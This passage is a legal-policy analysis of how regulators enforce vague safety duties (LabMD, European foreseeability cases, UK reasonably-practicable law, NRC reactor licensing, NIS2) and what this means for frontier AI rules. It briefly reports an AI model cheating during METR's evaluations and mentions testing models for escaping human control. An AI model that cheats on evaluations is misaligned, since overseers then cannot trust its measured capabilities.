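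Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision would change. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* noted that the court had not decided the limits of the FTC's power over data security, and suggested that the FTC might respond with more specific orders. Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, thought the decision threatened more, including existing settlement orders and the FTC's practice of defining reasonable security case by case. The FTC began writing more detailed orders in 2019. An AI regulator could do the same only if it knew which safeguards to name. Otherwise, it might prove that a developer had fallen short and still be unable to write an order that a court would enforce.

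### Foreseeability in Europe

European human rights law reaches similar results with a different test. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids a state to punish an act that was not an offence when it was committed. The European Court of Human Rights reads this as requiring the offence to be foreseeable, and it takes its definition of foreseeability from *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). English judges had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. The newspaper argued that the English law of contempt was too uncertain to meet the Convention's requirement that restrictions on free expression be "prescribed by law".

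The Strasbourg judges held that people must be able to foresee the consequences of an action to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances, with legal advice if necessary. They did not require certainty, and they accepted that many laws are inevitably vague. English contempt law met this test. The newspaper won on a separate ground, because the judges found the restriction unnecessary in a democratic society.

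Professionals have to make a greater effort than other people to find out what the law requires. *Cantoni v. France* (1996) concerned a supermarket manager whom French courts had convicted of unlawfully selling medicines, including vitamin C. Although French courts had not all agreed on what counted as a medicine, the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 7. It reasoned that professionals are used to proceeding cautiously and can take special care to assess the risks of their work. With proper advice, the manager should have realised that he might face prosecution.

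*Soros v. France* (2011) extended this to conduct without a close precedent. French courts had convicted the investor George Soros of insider trading for buying shares in the bank Société Générale, and he objected that the law had been too unclear. The Strasbourg court rejected this objection by four votes to three. It held that someone with his experience should have been especially prudent because no comparable case had come before the French courts.

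These cases concerned criminal convictions, but the European Court of Human Rights defines criminal penalties more broadly than most national legal systems do. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), it treated a competition authority's €6 million fine as criminal under the right to a fair trial. A large fine on an AI developer could therefore be subject to the foreseeability test.

A frontier AI developer would find it hard to present itself as an uninformed citizen, because it has lawyers and safety researchers and usually knows more about its model than the authority does. But professional status obliges a firm only to find out what somebody could have told it. If no competent adviser in 2026 could have said whether the law required a certain safeguard, the developer has a better argument than the supermarket manager had. That argument will weaken as guidance and judgments accumulate,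 including European rulings on what counts as appropriate data security. It is also much weaker for a developer that did no testing than for one that chose the wrong test.

Courts will seldom refuse to punish a serious breach because the duty's exact content was not set in advance. But if the test depends on firms foreseeing what a court could decide, they have to guess how much care is enough, and they may guess badly.

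### When it is worth specifying the law

Kaplow's article on rules and standards also compared their costs. Rules cost more to write than standards, because somebody has to investigate the problem before anyone acts. But under a standard, each firm has to predict what the standard requires, and each court has to work it out again. A rule therefore makes more sense the more often similar situations occur.

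Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule costs €5 million to develop and saves €100,000 in legal advice and litigation per decision compared with a standard. The rule recovers its cost after 50 decisions. If changes in technology make it obsolete within a year, it recovers its cost only if those 50 decisions occur within that year.

This helps explain why legislators often choose standards for frontier AI. There are only a few developers, and a testing rule written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. But some questions recur at every release, such as how soon a developer must report an incident. A rule is more attractive for these because the answer stays useful for longer.

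Kaplow was also concerned with how a law affects behaviour, which it can do only through what a firm knows or expects when it makes a decision. If a court in 2030 relies on research from 2029 to decide what was appropriate in 2026, its judgment may be more accurate, but that research could not have helped the firm choose a safeguard in 2026.

A standard can become more like a rule as courts decide cases, because firms can consult the earlier decisions, but this depends on someone publishing the reasons for them. The Third Circuit noted that nearly all of the FTC's cybersecurity cases had ended in settlement. Other companies may learn less from a decade of settlements than from a few reasoned judgments.

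### How firms respond when they cannot see the line

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Richard Craswell and John Calfee, 1986) analyses how an uncertain standard changes the amount of care a firm takes. A firm might escape liability even if it takes too little care, which tempts it to save money. But extra care also makes liability less likely, which gives the firm a reason to spend more than the law requires. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the chance of liability falls as care increases.

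A small example shows both effects. Suppose a firm can spend 0, 4 or 6 on care, the appropriate level is 4, and the penalty for a breach is 20. The firm chooses the level that minimizes its spending on care plus the expected penalty.

If the law clearly requires the firm to spend 4 and the authority detects every breach, a firm that spends nothing pays 20 in penalties. Spending either 4 or 6 avoids the penalties, so the firm spends 4.

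Now suppose the standard is uncertain. The firm thinks it has a 0.9 chance of liability if it spends nothing, 0.4 if it spends 4, and 0.1 if it spends 6. Spending nothing costs 0.9 × 20 = 18 on average. Spending 4 costs 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12, and spending 6 costs 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 8. The firm chooses 6, because spending 2 more than 4 reduces its expected penalty by 6.

If the authority detects only a quarter of breaches, expected penalties fall by three quarters. Under the uncertain standard, the three options now cost 4.5, 6 and 6.5, so the firm spends nothing. Under the clear standard, they cost 5, 4 and 6, so the firm still spends 4.

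| Spending on care | Clear standard, every breach detected | Uncertain standard, every breach detected | Clear standard, a quarter detected | Uncertain standard, a quarter detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Firm's choice | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The same open standard can therefore produce too much care or none, depending on how likely the authority is to notice a breach. A larger fine does not solve this. If the authority detects a quarter of breaches and doubles the fine to 40, options 0, 4 and 6 cost the firm 9, 8 and 7, so it chooses 6. With these probabilities no fine will make it choose 4, because the firm switches directly from 0 to 6 as the fine rises past 30.

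Guidance can make a duty enforceable without settling every case. Suppose a firm can spend 0, 4 or 6 on precautions and must pay 20 if it is found liable. The authority publishes examples that lead the firm to estimate its chance of liability at 0.95, 0.1 and 0.05 for those three options if every breach is detected. Its expected total costs are then 19, 6 and 7. If the authority detects only a quarter of breaches, they are 4.75, 4.5 and 6.25. Spending 4 is cheapest in both cases, so the firm chooses it, even though it still can't be certain that 4 is enough.

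In the opposite case, the standard is so unclear that care hardly affects the outcome. If the firm expects a 0.5 chance of liability when it spends nothing, 0.45 when it spends 4 and 0.4 when it spends 6, its expected costs are 10, 13 and 14. It therefore spends nothing, even though the authority detects every breach. This fits Craswell and Calfee's general finding that a little uncertainty tends to produce excessive care and a lot tends to produce too little. Too little care seems a serious possibility for frontier AI, where assessors' estimates can differ widely.

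The example is simplified. Real firms also worry about their reputation and about causing harm, and some will pay extra to avoid any risk of a large fine. The example also assumes that somebody knows 4 is the right amount. A regulator that mistakenly publishes a clear standard of 2 will probably get 2, and that mistake is a real danger when nobody can measure the risk well.

### Starting with principles and adding rules

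Schuett and colleagues want frontier AI regulation to start from principles and add rules later. They considered nine safety practices separately, asking how specific the law could sensibly be about each and who should supply the detail.

They thought requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract for now, because the best way to draw out a model's full abilities can differ between models, and the model's own developer is best placed to find it. Requirements to report information to governments could be quite specific, because what governments needed to know was fairly clear and developers had commercial reasons to withhold it. Requirements for security controls could be moderately specific, because AI security was a young field but national security experts already knew a lot about protecting valuable information.

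This is sensible and broadly agrees with Kaplow's analysis. But it gives developers the least notice about the hardest questions, such as how much testing is enough and which safeguards a given capability requires.

Schuett and colleagues stated their assumptions and accepted that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these proved wrong. One assumption was that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They can certainly afford legal advice, but the firm in the example also handles uncertainty, and does so by spending nothing when the authority detects few breaches. The close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommended alongside principles is therefore essential, particularly as they also assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

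The EU's Code of Practice shows how a text can fall between a principle and a rule. Its third draft, from March 2025, required developers to assess risks at "appropriate milestones" during training, such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective computing power. It also required them to allow enough time to evaluate a model, and suggested that allowing at least 20 business days could indicate that they had. Numbers like these can reduce a firm's uncertainty, as the guidance does in the example, without binding the firm in every case.

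Testing requirements help only if firms can meet them and know what to do with the results. Inference Magazine doubted that 20 days would be enough to test a model's full abilities in hacking, weapons, manipulation and escaping human control. It also asked what a developer should conclude if 6 out of 100 copies of a model completed a dangerous task, or if 60 did. The draft specified roughly when to test and for how long, but a developer could follow it exactly and still not know which result should make it stop.

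Legislators have since divided the duties much as Schuett and colleagues suggested. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, sets a deadline in days for reporting critical safety incidents but lets developers write their own safety frameworks. Neither that law nor the EU's AI Act gives a figure for how much risk is acceptable. So far, legislators have moved further towards rules for reporting than for safety measures.

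## How did workplace and nuclear safety regulators enforce duties without reliable risk figures?

British employers and operators of American nuclear power stations had open-ended safety duties long before anyone could measure their risks well. British law dealt with this by making employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more. The American nuclear regulator required each plant to withstand a prescribed list of accidents, and mostly avoided relying on how likely an accident was.

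### Gross disproportion

The British test comes from a lawsuit over a mining death. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides from the Barbados Ministry of Labour.

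The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of roads in their mines. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". In 1949 Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count.

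The widow won. Asquith called the exercise a computation, but nobody had to calculate the chance of a roof fall. The Board had to prove the disproportion, so any doubt about the size of the risk counted against the Board.

### Proving a crime by proving a risk

In the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Parliament extended this approach to almost all work. Section 2 requires employers to ensure their employees' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the work might endanger, such as visitors and neighbours. Breach is a crime. The prosecution must first prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, according to Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011). Section 40 then requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

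Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was harmed. In the Science Museum case (1993), inspectors had found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The trustees argued that the prosecution had to show that the public had actually been in danger, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. According to guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, the court held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger.

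The prosecution also does not need to know what went wrong. CMS's *R v Chargot*, a law firm's account of the leading case, describes how Shaun Riley died in 2003 when his dumper truck tipped over at a construction site and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody witnessed the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause. Prosecutors would probably have lost if they had needed to identify the precaution that would have saved him.

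The House of Lords upheld the convictions in 2008. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, prosecutors had to prove only that the employer had not achieved the safety the Act required. They did not have to identify specific breaches, but they had to do more than assert that conditions were dangerous, and they had to give the defendants fair notice of the case against them. Because this is notice of the accusation, an employer can't use it to learn beforehand which precautions the law requires.

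The prosecution still has to prove something about the size of the risk. Lord Hope said in *Chargot* that the Act covers material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, and does not aim for an entirely risk-free workplace. Earlier in 2008, the Court of Appeal had quashed the conviction of a headmaster after a three-year-old pupil fell from playground steps. New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008) reports the court's view that the risk must be real rather than fanciful or hypothetical, and that no objective test separates the two in every case. But in 2011 the same court upheld a sweet factory's conviction over the death of a worker trapped in a jelly-bean machine. New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) interprets the ruling as requiring employers to look beyond obvious risks.

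A prosecutor therefore has to show that the risk was above a low threshold, while the employer has to make the much harder comparison between the risk and the cost of reducing it.

### Was the reversed burden fair?

The prosecution must normally prove the whole of a criminal offence, so defendants argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal-law blog, quotes Lord Hope's acceptance in *Chargot* that section 40 reverses the burden of proof. He said that whether this is justified depends on the particular provision and the circumstances, not on a rule of thumb, and the Lords found that it was justified here. The Court of Appeal had given the main reasons in *R v Davies* (2002): employers choose to engage in the regulated activity, and they know what precautions they considered and why they rejected them.

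The European Commission, by contrast, attacked the British scheme as too lenient. A 1989 directive requires employers to keep their workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work", and according to its preamble, safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The Commission argued that Britain was breaching the directive by letting employers escape responsibility when precautions cost too much. The British government replied that employers were automatically liable unless they proved a narrow defence, and that courts ignored an employer's finances when applying that defence.

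In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive does not require employers to be liable regardless of fault. The Commission had also conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk and might properly take no precautions against a very small one, but it had not explained clearly what the duty required instead. The court held that the Commission had to prove the alleged infringement without relying on presumptions and had failed to do so, but it did not declare the British test correct. The burden of proof, which makes the British clause effective against employers, thus also protected the clause from the Commission's challenge.

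### How inspectors decide what is enough

HSE has turned gross disproportion into a rough arithmetical test. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' draft summary of HSE's views, says a firm can reject a precaution if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". This factor is the k in the cost comparison for AI safeguards. HSE's guidance for its own staff gives the starting points its nuclear inspectors use, which come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

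Suppose a precaution costs £500,000 and its expected benefit is worth £200,000, so the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. The firm must take the precaution if it protects workers, where the factor is 3, but not if it protects the public from a low risk, where the factor is 2. If the public risk were high, the factor would be 10, and the firm would have to spend up to £2 million for the same benefit.

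These are rules of thumb, and HSE has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross. It argues that giving more weight to the benefits as the risk rises also partly compensates for imprecise estimates. For example, a factor of 10 could offset a tenfold underestimate of a precaution's benefit. But HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. If estimates of the benefit differ a hundredfold, as they could for a frontier AI safeguard, even the highest of these factors is too small to cover the range.

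Inspectors rarely do this calculation. HSE says it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a firm does with "relevant good practice", which often means official codes and guidance. A firm that follows such guidance generally doesn't have to assess the risk and cost explicitly, because the people who wrote it have already considered them. For example, an inspector can check a machine guard against a published description without estimating how many hand injuries the machine would cause.

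HSE adds that a practice isn't necessarily good enough just because the whole industry follows it, and that new technology can raise the standard. It also doesn't consider whether a particular firm can afford a precaution, unlike NIS2, which takes a firm's size into account. But comparison with good practice works only if somebody has established what good practice is. Where nobody has, HSE expects the firm to make an explicit assessment, so the lack of reliable risk figures becomes a problem again.

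### Judging a firm by what people knew

The law on factory noise shows how an open-ended duty develops as measurement improves. In 1963 a British government committee under Sir Alan Wilson considered whether to legislate. Scientists knew roughly what levels of continuous noise damaged hearing, but they could not predict who was susceptible. There was also little information about the noise in each industry or the cost of reducing it. The committee concluded that an early law would have to be so general as to be "impossible to enforce effectively", and it recommended voluntary action and more research.

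That was partly right. By 1970 researchers could predict what share of a workforce would lose hearing at a given exposure. In 1972 the government published a code recommending a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. But consistent with Hart's point about clear cases, courts did not need a mature method to deal with the worst exposures. In a judgment reported in 1972, a court held an employer negligent for exposing a worker to about 115 to 120 decibels without ear protection, even though no statute dealt specifically with factory noise.

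The harder cases involved noise just below the recommended limit. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the claim of a woman who had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory since 1971. For 18 years the noise was around 85 decibels, and she suffered slight hearing loss. She relied partly on section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

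The Court of Appeal had held that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. In its view, a British Standard published in 1976 allowed anyone with modest mathematical skill to estimate the risk, so her employer should have provided ear protectors by January 1978. The Supreme Court reversed this three to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that courts must judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time, because otherwise they would be applying today's views to decisions employers made decades ago.

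According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, the 1972 code was clear official guidance that an average employer could rely on until the late 1980s. The judges allowed two more years for firms to introduce protection, so average employers were not liable before 1990. Two better-informed companies were potentially liable from the start of 1985. One belonged to the textile group Courtaulds. In the first half of 1983, the group's legal department and medical officer had strongly recommended ear protectors for workers exposed to 85 to 90 decibels. Courtaulds was meanwhile arguing on economic grounds against a European proposal for legislation.

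The two dissenting judges thought employers should have acted in the late 1970s, because they could have known about the danger by 1976 and ear protectors were not unduly expensive. This objection is serious because the missing figures were available by then. A regulator can weaken the duty it is trying to clarify if it publishes a number too early, and in this case an official limit that later proved too lenient protected average employers for another decade.

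Lord Mance also questioned the gross disproportion test. He called a requirement of at least "substantial disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires employers to show only that they did all that was reasonably practicable. His decision didn't depend on this remark, since he had already found that the employer's duty depended on the standards of the time. HSE's guidance still uses gross disproportion. SHP, a British safety magazine, points out that Edwards's widow brought a civil claim, decades before the 1974 Act created its criminal duties.

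The dispute has since reached nuclear policy. Nail (2025), writing for a British law firm, reports that a recommendation about the test by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce has important implications well beyond the nuclear industry. The foreword to the taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) attributes high costs and delays partly to a system that punishes failure but can't reward success. Dropping the word "gross" would reduce how much firms have to spend, but it would not by itself change who has to prove the case. The burden of proof is probably more useful than the word "gross" to a regulator without reliable figures.

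### The American attempt to calculate reactor risk

American nuclear law also sets an open-ended standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but the statute gives no figure for what is adequate. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the Reactor Safety Study for the NRC in 1975. Severe reactor accidents were too rare for their probability to be estimated from past cases, so the study tried to calculate it from smaller failures.

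The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces the component failures that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gives the probability of the accident that branch describes.

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a single event such as a fire also disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. An analyst who had perfect data on each pump but overlooked the fire would underestimate the risk of losing both by a factor of about 11. In March 1975, before the team published its final report, a worker at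 the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a cable fire that disabled several safety systems at once.

The study estimated that a reactor's fuel had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of overheating and melting, known as a core melt. It suggested that its accident probabilities might be about five times too high or too low. Its executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with everyday dangers, and put an individual's chance of being killed by a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year.

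The NRC later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their error bands. The group's concerns included thin data, faulty statistics and the difficulty of modelling human behaviour and common-cause failures. It also thought the executive summary described the study poorly.

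However, the Lewis group thought that event and fault trees, the study's underlying method, had made reactor safety research more rational, and it wanted the NRC to use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable. It still let its staff use parts of the study where the data and methods were good enough.

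### What the NRC enforced instead

The NRC could still enforce safety duties after the withdrawal, because reactor licences had never depended on that figure. An applicant had to show that its plant could withstand "design-basis accidents", a prescribed set that included the complete break of the largest cooling pipe. The NRC could enforce this requirement without knowing how often such pipes break.

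A rule adopted in 1973 requires the emergency cooling system to keep the fuel's metal casing below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during that accident. The original rule also required deliberately pessimistic calculations. For example, operators had to assume that the fuel would produce 20% more heat after shutdown than the accepted standard predicted. This safety margin allowed for errors in the calculations without anyone having to agree on how large they were.

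The NRC also required enough redundancy for the cooling system to work even if the plant lost outside power and any single component failed. Conditions in each licence turned these requirements into duties for daily operation. For example, if one of a plant's emergency generators was out of service, the operator typically had 72 hours to repair it before it had to start shutting the reactor down, and an inspector could enforce this limit by checking how long the generator had been out.

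Rules like these are enforceable, but they can target the wrong accidents. In March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident combined a small leak with human error. The Reactor Safety Study had identified both as important contributors to risk, and that finding would have been useful even though the study's overall risk figure was unreliable.

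After the accident the NRC gradually relied more on probabilities. Under its 1986 safety goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal was about 5 in 10 million. A similar goal covered cancer. The NRC did not make these figures conditions of a licence, so no operator broke the law merely because an analyst calculated a higher risk.

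In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC decided to use probabilistic assessment more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed. The assessments were to complement the requirements based on prescribed accidents and layers of protection. Twenty years after the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC still did not want to enforce the law through a single estimate of risk.

### Which parts could work for frontier AI?

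In 1975, nuclear analysts couldn't look up how often reactor cores melted, but they had records of how often valves stuck and pumps failed to start. Frontier AI has no comparable data, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates and developers often replace models within months. Anthropic's count of intrusions during its hacking tests can't fill this gap, because every intrusion depended on a misconfigured test environment.

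Frontier AI also lacks a well-understood physical process. Engineers can calculate how much heat reactor fuel will give off after shutdown, and so how much cooling it needs, but nobody can calculate from the numbers inside an AI model what it will do in every situation. Harm from AI may also depend on a person who wants to cause it and adapts to the safeguards, which is not true of an accident such as a broken pipe.

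This makes safety margins difficult to copy. A regulator could require extra safeguards well before a model reached a dangerous level of skill, but it would need a reliable scale to set the margin. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating that this choice alone could put a developer above or below a threshold. Redundancy is easier to copy, as long as the safeguards don't all fail against the same attack.

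Under nuclear licensing, an applicant could not run its reactor until it had shown that the cooling system would work, so it had to produce the evidence and bear the cost of delay. The main laws on frontier AI do not require a regulator's approval before each release. This is the legislators' choice rather than a result of scientific ignorance.

The British duty applied to new hazards without prescribed accidents or component data, so the nuclear comparison may make enforcement look harder than it is. Prosecutors used the 1974 Act against the Science Museum over legionella, a bacterium scientists identified only in 1977, and did not have to estimate how many visitors would fall ill. The Supreme Court also accepted that section 29 covered noise, although nobody seems to have had noise in mind when Parliament passed it.

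This reply is strongest for dangers that have already appeared. A developer whose models have broken into real companies during tests can hardly call that risk fanciful. The reply is weaker for an AI-assisted pandemic, because experts disagree about how much current models would help an attacker, and a prosecutor would have to prove a material risk before the burden shifted. There is also little established good practice to compare a developer against, and the few companies that could establish it are the ones the law is supposed to restrain.

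*Baker* suggests that frontier developers could not use average industry knowledge as a defence, because better-informed employers had to act five years before the others. The danger is that a company that studies its risks carefully may acquire duties that a less curious competitor avoids. British negligence law reduces this danger by judging employers on what they ought to know as well as what they do know, and by requiring them to keep reasonably up to date. A developer that declined to run a test its competitors considered routine would have trouble using its ignorance of the result as a defence. That defence would be much stronger if no developer had yet devised the test.

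## How do critical-infrastructure laws scale security duties to risk, and how are breaches proved?

Electricity and water companies must defend against attackers who change their methods when a defence works. In this respect they resemble frontier AI developers more than nuclear plants or factories do. The main infrastructure security laws sort operators by facts such as size and sector, then use lists, audits and the operators' own documents to judge whether each has done enough, so they do not depend on measuring the risk of attack.

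### Why cyber risk is hard to measure

An engineer can estimate how much a steel prop reduces the chance of a roof fall. The benefit of a stronger password is harder to estimate, because an attacker who can't guess it may send a fraudulent email instead or attack another company. The UK government's plan to ban ransom payments by public bodies and infrastructure operators raises the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) notes that attackers might move to private companies outside the ban. That would make hospitals safer but might not reduce the risk to the country as a whole.

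Records of past attacks are also incomplete. The Cabinet Office believes significant ransomware cases may go unreported each year, and the government wants to make medium and large businesses report them. Surveys capture some unreported attacks, but only those that firms noticed. In the official British survey for 2025/26, cited in Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, 43% of all businesses identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 69% of large ones. Large businesses may be more attractive targets or may just be better at detecting attacks.

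Even official counts are hard to interpret. According to *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm TLT, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 89 "nationally significant" incidents in one year and 204 the next. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* gives 80 for the latest year, out of 1,831 reports. The danger may have more than doubled and then fallen by 60%, or reporting or classification may have changed.

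Estimates of losses vary in quality. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* cites government figures showing that an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for the National Health Service, led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public £32.7 million. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) cites a cost of over $12 billion and 77 million victims for the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit. Multiplying 77 million by $165, IBM's 2023 estimate of the average cost per stolen record, gives $12.7 billion, so the total was probably extrapolated from an average rather than added up from recorded losses.

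However, regulators know a lot about how attackers get in. techUK reports that most successful attacks still involve exploiting known software flaws, using weak login details or deceiving staff. A regulator that can't estimate the chance of an attack on a particular water company can still be confident that the company should replace its default passwords, because doing so costs almost nothing.

### Who is essential and who is important

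NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), assigns operators to tiers mainly by sector and size. Its first annex lists sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, and its second lists sectors such as food, chemicals and waste. A firm in a listed sector normally has duties under NIS2 if it is at least medium-sized, which generally means having 50 or more staff. It is "essential" if it is in a first-annex sector and is larger than medium-sized, which under EU definitions means having at least 250 staff, or both a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most other covered firms are "important".

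A private hospital with 260 staff is therefore essential, while one with 240 staff and modest finances is normally important, although an attack might endanger patients equally at both. A food manufacturer is normally important, however large. The directive corrects some of these results. Certain internet infrastructure firms are essential at any size, and governments can upgrade a firm that is the country's only provider of a critical service or whose failure could seriously affect public safety. Such upgrades require judgement about risk, but most classifications do not. Steen and Shabani (2025), in *A NIS2 pan-European registry for identifying and classifying essential and important entities*, built Norway's security authority a prototype that classifies firms by algorithm and leaves unusual cases to officials.

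Entities in both tiers owe the same duty under Article 21. A hospital that hires its 250th employee doesn't have to make more frequent backups for that reason alone. The measures it must take still depend on the factors in Article 21, such as its exposure and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The tier determines how closely the authority supervises the hospital and how large a fine it could face.

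Firms can struggle to turn these factors into decisions. Galvão and colleagues worked with a large European manufacturer that wanted to align its security with NIS2. They found that the directive's wording doesn't translate directly into security controls and there are too many overlapping technical frameworks to choose from. They had to catalogue the relevant provisions, compare them with the company's existing practices and select priorities with its managers, and another competent team could reasonably have selected different priorities.

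### Supervision before and after a suspected breach

Under Article 32, an authority can inspect an essential entity at random, scan its systems for weaknesses and require regular audits without suspecting a breach. Under Article 33, it can act against an important entity only when it has evidence, an indication or information that the entity may not be complying. A tip-off or a reported incident could meet this low threshold, but an important entity with poor security and no visible incidents may escape attention for years. In the earlier worked example, a firm facing an uncertain standard spent nothing on care when the authority detected only a quarter of breaches. Important entities are closer to that firm's position than essential entities are.

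An authority can require a firm in either tier to undergo an independent audit, usually at the firm's expense, and then order the firm to carry out the auditor's recommendations by a deadline. Like other NIS2 orders, this replaces the open-ended duty with one that is easier to enforce.

A firm's own paperwork can also become evidence. Under Article 20, its management body must approve its security measures and oversee how they are carried out, and national law must allow the managers to be held liable for breaches. Under Article 21, a firm that finds it lacks one of the ten minimum measures must correct this without undue delay. If a firm noted in an internal report that it had no backup plan and then did nothing for a year, that would be strong evidence of a breach.

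NIS2 also lists violations that always count as serious: giving false information, repeated violations, failure to notify or remedy a significant incident, failure to fix problems after a binding instruction, and obstruction of audits. An authority can prove each of these without estimating how likely an attack was. The directive doesn't automatically treat weak security as serious, so an authority that wants a large fine has a reason to issue a binding instruction first.

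For breaches of Article 21, the maximum fine must be at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for important entities, and €10 million or 2% for essential ones. In both tiers, the percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum must therefore be at least €28 million if it is an important entity and €40 million if it is an essential one. Each country can decide whether to fine public administration bodies, so a government department may face only orders and publicity for a breach that would get a private company fined.

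### A list for some digital firms

The EU sets more detailed requirements for some digital businesses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other kinds of digital firm. Its annex sets out technical requirements for each of the ten minimum measures, according to Article 2, as reproduced in Springlex's *Technical and methodological requirements* (2024).

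The annex turns some general duties into duties with deadlines. For example, a cloud provider must review its risk assessment at least once a year, and its management must accept any risks that remain. An inspector can check this from meeting minutes. Other requirements still depend on the firm's assessment. The provider must plan its backups around how quickly it needs to recover, but the annex doesn't set one backup interval for every provider.

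Many of the requirements apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". A firm that decides not to follow one of these must document its reasons in a way that others can understand. A firm with neither the measure nor an explanation is in breach, and the authority can prove this without calculating the measure's benefit. If the firm has written a plausible explanation, the authority must show that it is wrong, and may again need an expert to contradict the firm's expert.

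### Britain: outcomes and profiles

Britain left the EU before NIS2 and still applies its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which also require "appropriate and proportionate" measures. Sector thresholds determine which operators must comply. A water company, for example, must comply once it supplies 200,000 people.

The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) divides good security into four objectives, 14 principles and about 40 outcomes, such as controlling who can access important systems. It lists good and bad indicators for each outcome but doesn't prescribe a technology for achieving it. An operator hasn't achieved an outcome if any of the bad indicators is true, and has fully achieved it only if all the good ones are. Many outcomes also have an intermediate grade.

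Regulators account for risk through the "profile", the set of grades they expect an operator to meet. They can apply a basic profile to some operators and an enhanced one to those that more capable attackers are likely to target. To do this, a regulator must judge the threat, but only once for a group of operators rather than in every inspection.

The NCSC intends the indicators to support expert judgement, not to serve as a checklist, so an operator can argue that an unusual arrangement achieves the same outcome. The CAF is also not law. An operator's failure to meet its CAF profile is good evidence of a breach, but the regulator must still conclude that the operator's measures weren't appropriate and proportionate.

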